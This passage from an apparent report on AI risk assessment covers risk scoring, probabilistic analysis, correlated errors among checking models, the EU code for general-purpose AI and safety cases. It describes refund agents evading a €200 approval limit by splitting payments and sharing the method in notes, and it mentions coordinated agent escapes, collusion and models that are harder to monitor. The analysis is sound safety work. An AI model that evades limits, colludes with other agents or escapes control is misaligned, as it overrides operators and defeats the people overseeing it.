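### A list without probabilities

STPA is a worst-case method. It identifies what could lead to a loss but does not estimate how often that would happen. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses and prioritizing the findings that trace back to the worst ones, which accounts for severity but not likelihood.

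Mylius defends the omission for frontier AI, where there are few data and the worst events have no precedent, so a calculated probability could give false confidence. The argument is weaker for the retailer, which has years of sales records and could count how often discounts have led to surpluses. The retailer also needs a way to decide which unsafe control actions to fix first. Seven of the twelve in its table lead to the same hazard and therefore to the same losses, so if its engineers have time to fix only two of those seven this month, they can't choose between them by ranking the losses.

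## Scoring, ranking and estimating the probability of risks

Unlike STPA, failure mode and effects analysis includes a simple ranking that takes likelihood into account. As Shefa and Topcu describe it, the analyst scores each failure mode for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detectability (how hard it is to notice). Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*, which ranges from 1 to 1,000 if each score runs from 1 to 10. Engineers start with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

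### Why scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose the retailer compares two failures. In one, the ordering component buys too much stock, as it did with the kettles. In the other, all three checking agents approve a false statement that a dangerous heater is safe, and thousands of customers rely on it. The last column of the table gives the *expected loss*, each failure's yearly frequency multiplied by its cost.

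| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detectability | Risk priority number | Frequency and cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overbuying | 3 × 6 × 6 | 108 | Six times a year, €20,000 each | €120,000 |
| Joint failure of the checking agents | 9 × 2 × 5 | 90 | 2% yearly chance, €50 million | €1 million |

Overbuying has the higher risk priority number, but the joint failure has an expected loss about eight times as large. The joint failure costs 2,500 times as much as one case of overbuying, but its severity score is only three times as high. Overbuying is 300 times as frequent, but its occurrence score is also only three times as high. Severity times occurrence is therefore the same for both failures, 18, and the ranking depends on the detectability scores. Those scores may also count detection twice, because the €20,000 loss from overbuying already depends on how soon someone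 notices the surplus.

The scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them treats a 9 as three times as bad as a 3. If each extra point stood for a factor of ten, the analyst would have to add the scores instead. On such a scale, overbuying gets about 4.3 for cost and 0.8 for frequency, or 5.1 in total. The joint failure gets 7.7 and −1.7, or 6.0, so it ranks first.

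Small disagreements between analysts can also change the ranking. If another analyst gave the joint failure a 3 for occurrence instead of a 2, its risk priority number would rise from 90 to 135 and it would rank first.

A *risk matrix* avoids the multiplication by using a table. The analyst finds the row for a risk's likelihood and the column for its severity, and reads off a rating. The retailer's matrix might look like this:

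| Yearly chance | Loss under €50,000 | €50,000 to €500,000 | Over €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates both of the retailer's failures "medium", which hides the difference between them. It can also rank risks in the wrong order. For example, it rates a 12% chance of losing €60,000 (an expected loss of €7,200) "medium", but an 8% chance of losing €450,000 (an expected loss of €36,000) "low". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this *risk inversion* and illustrates it with Cox's fuel leak example.

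Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that national and international standards had encouraged matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. According to a summary by Talbot (2018), Cox also argued that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The retailer's pair is hard for a matrix to compare because one failure is frequent and cheap and the other is rare and expensive. Such pairs are probably common, because companies tend to deal first with failures that are both frequent and expensive.

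Talbot still finds matrices useful for keeping a workshop on track and getting quick results. That is a reasonable argument for using one to start a discussion, but a weaker argument for allocating money by its colours, especially at a retailer that has the sales records to estimate many of its losses in euros.

### Trees and shared causes

*Probabilistic risk assessment* uses estimated probabilities instead of scores, and calculates them from the events that lead to a harm. The method became prominent in the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely different sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core. The sequences of events to assess can come from an STPA or any other search for hazards.

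An *event tree* starts from one event and branches forward. Suppose the retailer's agents draft 100,000 replies a year and 1,000 of them contain a serious false statement. The tree branches at each checking agent, which either catches the statement or misses it. If each agent misses 10% of the false statements that reach it, 100 remain after the first check, 10 after the second and one after the third.

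A fault tree can also include probabilities. For a false statement to reach a customer, the draft must contain one and all three agents must miss it, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of these events. The false statement itself might come from a wrong product record or from the agent misreading a correct one. If the causes are independent and their probabilities are 0.6% and 0.4%, the chance of at least one is

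$$0.006 + 0.004 - 0.006 \times 0.004 \approx 0.01.$$

When multiplying along the event tree, the probability used for the second check should be the agent's miss rate for errors that the first agent has already missed. Using 10% again assumes that these errors are no harder to catch than the others. But the three agents run on the same language model, so if one misses an error, the others may well miss it too.

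A *common cause* is a single condition that makes several safeguards fail together. Let $p$ be the share of errors that each agent misses and $c$ the share of those misses that have a cause common to all three. Then the probability that all three miss an error is roughly

$$cp + \bigl((1-c)\,p\bigr)^3.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.3$, this probability is $0.03 + 0.07^3$, or about 3%. If the agents failed independently, it would be 0.1%. At 3%, about 30 serious false statements a year would reach customers instead of one.

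If the agents' errors were independent, adding a fourth agent would cut false statements from one a year to one in ten years. If 30% of misses had a common cause, there would still be 30 false statements a year, because the new agent would miss the same errors. The shop would do better to add a check that fails for different reasons, such as an ordinary program that looks up every product in a list of safety recalls. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence. If 30% of misses there also had a common cause, the layers together would miss about 3% of dangerous events instead of 0.01%.

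### How often language models make the same mistake

The 30% is an assumption, but recent measurements support the idea that language models share mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both had answered wrongly and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of these questions.

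*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that when models failed a question, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Any one of the retailer's checking agents can stop a reply without a vote, so the important figure for them is the 1.6% of questions that every model got wrong. Fifteen independent models would all have failed together on at most 0.003% of the questions, even if they had missed half of them on average. An older test, reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), also found more joint failures than one might expect, with all 37 models failing the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000.

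Some of these questions may be hard, which is itself a common cause of failure. Others may have a mistake in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong at once. This is a plausible explanation for the seven questions in the 2024 test on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. More importantly, agreement on an answer among models that have already failed is different from the chance that they fail together, so the 87% cannot replace the 30% in the retailer's calculation.

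The retailer could measure this share for its own agents by planting 1,000 false statements in draft replies and recording which ones each agent misses. If each agent missed about 100 and their errors were independent, all three would miss about one statement in common. If they missed 30 in common, the assumed share of 30% would be about right. The planted statements would have to resemble real errors, because a test made of obvious mistakes would be a poor measure of how well the agents catch subtle ones.

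When many organisations depend on the same model or on models with similar faults, researchers call this a *monoculture*, after a field planted with a single crop. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to if their models make the same mistakes. Better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Suppose the retailer upgraded its agents and halved each one's miss rate to 5%, but the share of misses with a common cause doubled to 60%. About 3% of errors would still get past all three agents, so customers would receive as many false statements as before, even though tests of each agent would show a large improvement.

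### Severity and likelihood bands for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. The assessor goes through a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, the assessor writes scenarios that trace a chain of events from the system to a harm. These include harms the system could cause through its mistakes and harms it could cause by doing something well, such as finding security flaws for a criminal.

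The assessor then places each scenario in one of six bands for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine bands for likelihood. The highest likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers odds longer than one in a trillion. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. To estimate likelihood, the assessor can break a scenario into steps, for example

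$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

If the estimates for three steps were 50%, 10% and 2%, multiplying them would give 0.1%. Each step needs written evidence and assumptions, so that a reader who doubts the result can find the step responsible. Evidence can come from other kinds of tests. For instance, if people trying to break a system got past its safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure could partly support the estimate for one step.

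The conversion table is a risk matrix, so some of Cox's criticism still applies. Bands based on factors of ten are much better than scores from 1 to 10, because they keep a €50 million loss far apart from a €20,000 one. But if the severity and likelihood bands each cover a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss.

Team members first make their own estimates, then compare reasons where they disagree. They keep the highest estimate that still seems justified, and the summary reports the highest risk level for each group of scenarios instead of an average. This prevents harmless scenarios from diluting a dangerous one, but it also biases the results upwards. Because a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same maximum as a system with fifty such scenarios, readers also need the accompanying count of scenarios in each cell.

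The framework is still incomplete for systems with many components. It lists ways harm spreads, such as many hospitals adopting similar models with the same bias. The retailer could use this list to consider whether its checking agents might fail together, but could not get the 3% from it. Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors still need better methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. The spreadsheet that implements the framework was an early version in its first user tests, so its estimates have no record of accuracy yet.

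### Numbers from experts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, estimates probabilities and losses as numbers instead of bands. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
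3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past cases where possible.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, usually test scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

The group applied the method to criminals and governments that use AI for hacking. Its lists of attackers, targets and methods could have been combined into 560 scenarios, and it modelled nine. The risk in each is the number of attackers, times the attacks each makes in a year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success does €200,000 of damage, for a yearly total of €20 million. If AI raised the attacks per attacker to 30 and the success rate to 8%, the total would be €48 million.

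To obtain the estimates, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). The nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals hold the data of small and medium-sized companies to ransom. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

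This procedure draws on expert estimation in other fields. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates to assess nuclear power plants. The paper recommends relying heavily on experts for AI because there are few precedents. But having few precedents also means that AI experts have had fewer chances to learn from their errors.

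Some of the nine experts' answers suggest how hard the task was. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure the group had been given for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should usually have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were hardly wider. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers.

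To combine the estimates, Murray and colleagues use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Such a network can represent common causes directly. Suppose 5% of the false statements at the retailer concern an unfamiliar kind of product, and each checking agent misses 60% of these. Each agent misses about 7.4% of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. If the agents' errors are otherwise independent, about 1.1% of false statements get past all three. That is less than the 3% calculated earlier, because here the common cause makes a miss more likely without making it certain. After two agents have missed a statement, the third has about a 48% chance of missing it too.

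A computer then draws a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges and calculates the total. It repeats this many times with different draws and experts. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single number. In the ransom scenario, the average total was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated totals, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the average.

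Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, because human experts are too scarce to cover every scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the total increase in risk could differ from the human figure by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five ran on the same model and could share its mistakes, like the retailer's checking agents.

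In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the modelled total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, rightly, because two ways of answering the same questions can produce estimates that differ tenfold. The results are more useful for comparing steps within a scenario and finding where experts disagree.

The method also has limits that matter for interacting components. Arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so an analyst would have to draw the kettle loop as separate weeks, with this week's price affecting this week's sales and then next week's forecast. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. They also leave out some known dependencies, including the possibility that more criminals will attempt an attack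 as it becomes easier.

### Can a guess be worse than no number?

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge much of Mylius's objection that a calculated probability can give false confidence when there is no precedent. People are poor at distinguishing very small probabilities, and nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never occurred. Even a manufacturer's calculation can be badly wrong, as with the airliner batteries. An assessor whose employer wants to release a product also has an incentive to choose a low number.

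But a decision about a risk can imply a probability even when no one has estimated one. Suppose the retailer could prevent the €50 million failure by paying people €200,000 a year to review every reply about safety. Judged only on average cost, this is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the failure is above 0.4%, since 0.4% of €50 million is €200,000. A manager who declines to pay on that basis is acting as if the chance were lower, and writing down the 0.4% lets others challenge that assumption.

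This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify a full set of estimates. The manager only has to judge whether the chance is above 0.4%, which may be possible even when nobody can say whether it is 2% or 5%. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that when the possible harm is very large, as in a global catastrophe, a plausible probability can matter for a decision even if its exact value is unknown.

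Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from an attack tenfold and the damage stays level, there is reason to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. To check their own process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, including three they had deliberately falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that a knowledgeable reader can catch some bad estimates, though the test involved only one person and a field with plenty of past cases.

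### Deciding when estimates differ by factors of ten

Suppose the retailer's experts put the yearly chance of the joint failure between 0.1% and 10%. The expected loss ranges from €50,000 to €5 million, so the failure might matter less than overbuying or far more. The retailer should report this range, because a single figure of €1 million would hide the experts' disagreement. The range can be even wider when a system amplifies its own errors. In the amplification formula from the flash crash, for example, values of $g$ from 0.8 to 0.98 give totals from 5 to 50 times the original shock.

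The shop can sometimes make a decision even when the range is wide. If the human reviewers cost only €20,000 a year, they would be worth hiring even at the lowest estimate. If they cost €200,000, the decision depends on the true value, so the shop has a reason to find out more.

The *value of information* is the amount by which a test would improve the decision on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the chance of the joint failure is either 0.1% or 3.9%, and the shop considers both equally likely. The average is 2%, so without a test it should hire the reviewers for €200,000. A perfect test would let it hire them only in the dangerous case. Its average yearly cost would then be

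$$0.5 \times €200{,}000 + 0.5 \times €50{,}000 = €125{,}000,$$

because in the safe case it would accept an expected loss of €50,000. The test is therefore worth up to €75,000 for each year in which its result holds. If the reviewers cost €20,000, the test would be worth nothing, because the shop would hire them whatever the result. Real tests are imperfect and worth less, but planting 1,000 false statements would probably cost far less than €75,000. Murray and colleagues likewise suggest directing new tests at the quantities whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper estimate of risk.

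The shop can also limit how bad a failure could be. Suppose the €50 million comes from 10,000 customers who each receive the same false advice and claim €5,000. If the system stopped after giving safety advice about one product to 100 customers and waited for a person, the greatest loss would be €500,000. Even with a 10% yearly chance of failure, the expected loss would be €50,000 a year. The experts' disagreement about the probability would then matter much less.

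Such a limit is particularly useful when a loss could bankrupt the company. A 2% chance of losing €50 million has the same expected loss as a certain cost of €1 million, but a shop with €10 million in the bank could survive only the certain cost. Aviation regulators deal with the worst outcomes separately. Murray and colleagues cite a US requirement that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues also recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because their own method probably underestimates them.

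When neither a test nor a limit settles the matter, the shop can favour choices it can undo. It could let the agents answer safety questions for 1% of customers for three months before extending this to everyone. It could buy the kettles in two orders of six weeks' supply and cancel the second if sales fall. Small orders may cost more, though, and a slow launch delays savings. The choices also stay reversible only while the shop keeps the means to go back. Once it has dismissed the employees who used to answer safety questions, switching off the agents would leave customers with no one to ask.

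## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI and the safety case

The retailer can choose how carefully to estimate its risks and which of them to accept. Companies that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union have less freedom, because the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce certain risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to do this.

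### Who must assess what

A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the language model behind the retailer's agents, can perform many kinds of task. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models *with systemic risk* must also assess and reduce that risk.

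The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

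A "systemic risk" here is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products other companies build on these models. This is narrower than harm to a whole market or society. The Digital Services Act uses the same term for the risks of an online service.

The retailer has none of these duties, although the supplier of its language model may. The shop's agents must tell customers that they are automated. Stricter rules for "high-risk" systems will apply from December 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these rules cover areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. They do not cover the shop's stocking of kettles.

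The code is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but it must still obey the Act. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

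### From identifying a risk to reporting it

A company that signs the chapter must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It begins by identifying systemic risks, and it must always include these four:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
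- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it develops scenarios of how the harm could come about.

Next, the company gathers evidence from evaluations of the model and from sources such as incident records, research and expert interviews. The evaluations must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already accepted as safe or the company searched early and found no one qualified.

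The company then estimates each risk's probability and severity. It may use a probability distribution, but the code also accepts a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high". Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that no one can compare. The matrix also has the faults that Cox described.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its results with risk *tiers* that it has set in advance. It must define each tier by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must lie above what the model can do now. The company also needs a safety margin. For example, if a tier began at 50% success on a set of hacking tasks, the company might act once a model completed 40% of them.

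The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. It reports the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision, describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. After release, the company must monitor the model and report serious incidents. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

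### How far the chapter covers interaction

An appendix to the code lists factors that can give rise to systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, fail to coordinate with them or come into conflict with them. Other factors are access to tools and other models, the ability to run many copies in parallel, and the number of businesses and people that use the model. The code also suggests safeguards, including ways to identify agents and special protocols for communication between them.

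But companies use this list to find risks from their own models. Samwald and colleagues state that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models and "not AI systems", although an assessment should take account of software that a model may foreseeably be built into. The clearest basis for testing groups of agents is a rule that evaluations must match the expected use of the model, for instance with equivalent tools and surrounding software. If a developer plans a product in which hundreds of agents cooperate, it should arguably test hundreds together. The rule does not explicitly require this, so a developer could claim that testing one agent with the same tools is enough.

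The table applies the chapter to some of the harms discussed earlier.

| Harm | Who would have to assess it under the chapter |
|---|---|
| Many agents on one developer's model attack another company | The developer, as a risk of cyberattack or loss of control |
| Many firms rent one model and make the same mistake | The model's provider, if the harm is large and specific to the most advanced models |
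| Agents on different developers' models form a cartel | No one for the whole group; each provider considers its own model's tendency to collude |
| Q-learning programs keep prices high | No one, because they are not general-purpose models |
| The retailer's forecaster and pricing component cause a surplus | No one, for the same reason |

Even a cartel of agents that all run on one advanced model might not count as a systemic risk under the code. The drafters mention economic security as an example of what a systemic risk can threaten, but the risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the Q-learning programs kept prices high without them.

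One reason to start with the model is that a single provider can do work that thousands of customers would otherwise repeat with less skill and less access. The provider can also test the model with its safeguards removed, and retrain or withdraw it, while the retailer can't do any of these things. No one can list every group that a model's copies will join, but improving the model may help in many of them. In the consulting experiments by Shen and colleagues, teams behaved less ethically than agents working alone, but this difference nearly disappeared when Anthropic's newer model replaced the older one.

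CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it. The drafters had to work within the Act, which places these duties on model providers. In their statement, they mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

The main criticism is that safe models do not guarantee a safe group. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers do not design the models behind agents with the risks of interaction in mind. The evidence also supports this criticism, because the same change of model left the team penalty in the news task as large as before. It is sensible to assess the model first, but someone also has to examine the groups in which it works. Developers could do part of this by testing their models alongside competitors' models, without a new law making anyone else responsible.

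### OpenAI's framework

Each company that signs the chapter must write a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its framework. It covers the four required risks and sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

A model in the lowest cyber tier gives help equivalent to public sources, or some technical help with known attack methods. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

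OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and instructions may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not release the model.

OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation. It considers its approach exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, since a campaign by a thousand fake accounts may be visible in usage records but not in a test of one conversation. However, the code requires tiers for all four risks it names, including manipulation, and allows other criteria only for risks beyond those four. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

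All nine published tiers describe what a single model can do, sometimes with tools. None mentions many copies working together, which is how the July attack on Hugging Face happened. That attack also began in an internal test. OpenAI applies the framework mainly to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight.

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the summer's incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In December it was still assessing their replies, which should help show whether either company now assesses groups of agents as well as single models.

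### A safety case for a group of agents

The report to the AI Office must justify the decision to proceed, and a *safety case* is a more demanding kind of justification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case must use evidence to show that a system is safe enough under stated conditions of use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

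A framework applies to all of a company's advanced models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. In a safety case, the developer must show that the system stays below the framework's tiers and explain why a system below those tiers is safe enough.

Suppose the retailer wants 100 agents, all on the same model, to process refunds overnight. Each may pay a customer up to €200 and needs a person's approval for more. The agents cannot send one another messages, but they can read and add notes on customers' records. A safety case might look like this:

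| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | 100 refund agents, one night at a time, with the tools described |
| Objective | The chance that any agent evades the €200 limit is below 0.1% a night |
| Evidence | One agent, tested alone on 3,000 simulated nights, never evaded the limit |
| Argument about one agent | Each agent is therefore very unlikely to evade the limit |
| **Inference from one agent to the group** | **The 100 agents together are therefore safe enough** |

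The inference in bold fails even if the agents never affect one another. If $p$ is the chance that one agent evades the limit on a given night, the chance of seeing no evasion in 3,000 independent nights is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so the test cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. With 100 independent agents, the chance of at least one evasion would then be

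$$1-(1-0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%,$$

which is almost a hundred times the limit.

Interaction could make this worse. One agent might discover that it can issue a €600 refund without approval by splitting it into three payments of €200, and record the method in a customer's notes. Other agents could then read the notes and copy the method. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this, because there would be no notes from other agents.

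The retailer could instead simulate the whole group for 3,000 nights, or 300,000 agent-nights. If no agent evaded the limit, the result would support the 0.1% objective directly. Testing one agent alone thoroughly enough to support the same objective would take just as many agent-nights, and would still depend on the assumption that the agents do not influence one another. The group test therefore gives better evidence, provided that the simulated customers and records resemble the real ones.

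### Criticism of safety cases

Other industries have long used safety cases, and Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers and developers have adopted the term without enough of the method. Much of the work they criticise concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, with the argument that the model is safe because its developer found no serious problem in tests. They reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced risks throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing.

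They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This resembles the argument against testing components one by one. They warn that without a continuing search for hazards, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand how a change to an engine affects its behaviour much better than how a change in training affects a language model, so AI developers have to rely more on tests. But the July attack, which came after the paper, supports its main point. A safety case limited to release would not have covered an internal test, and OpenAI partly blamed the agents' coordination on the way it had trained them. The code improves on such a safety case by also requiring lighter evaluations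 during development.

Buhl and colleagues used release only as their main example. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and they cite critics, including Leveson, who fear that safety cases give false assurance. The retailer's example justifies some of this concern, because a table with a clear scope and 3,000 successful tests can look convincing even when its central inference is wrong.

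### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

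The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

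In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a report based on a news agency interview. The Commission later also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission is also preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. Uuk recounts that campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to ensure officials can verify what developers report, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. This concern applies especially to groups of agents, since an outsider may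 not know how many copies a developer ran together.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. The AI Act's research exemptions could make it difficult to penalise a company for an attack that began in an internal test, but the sources said the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment during that research.
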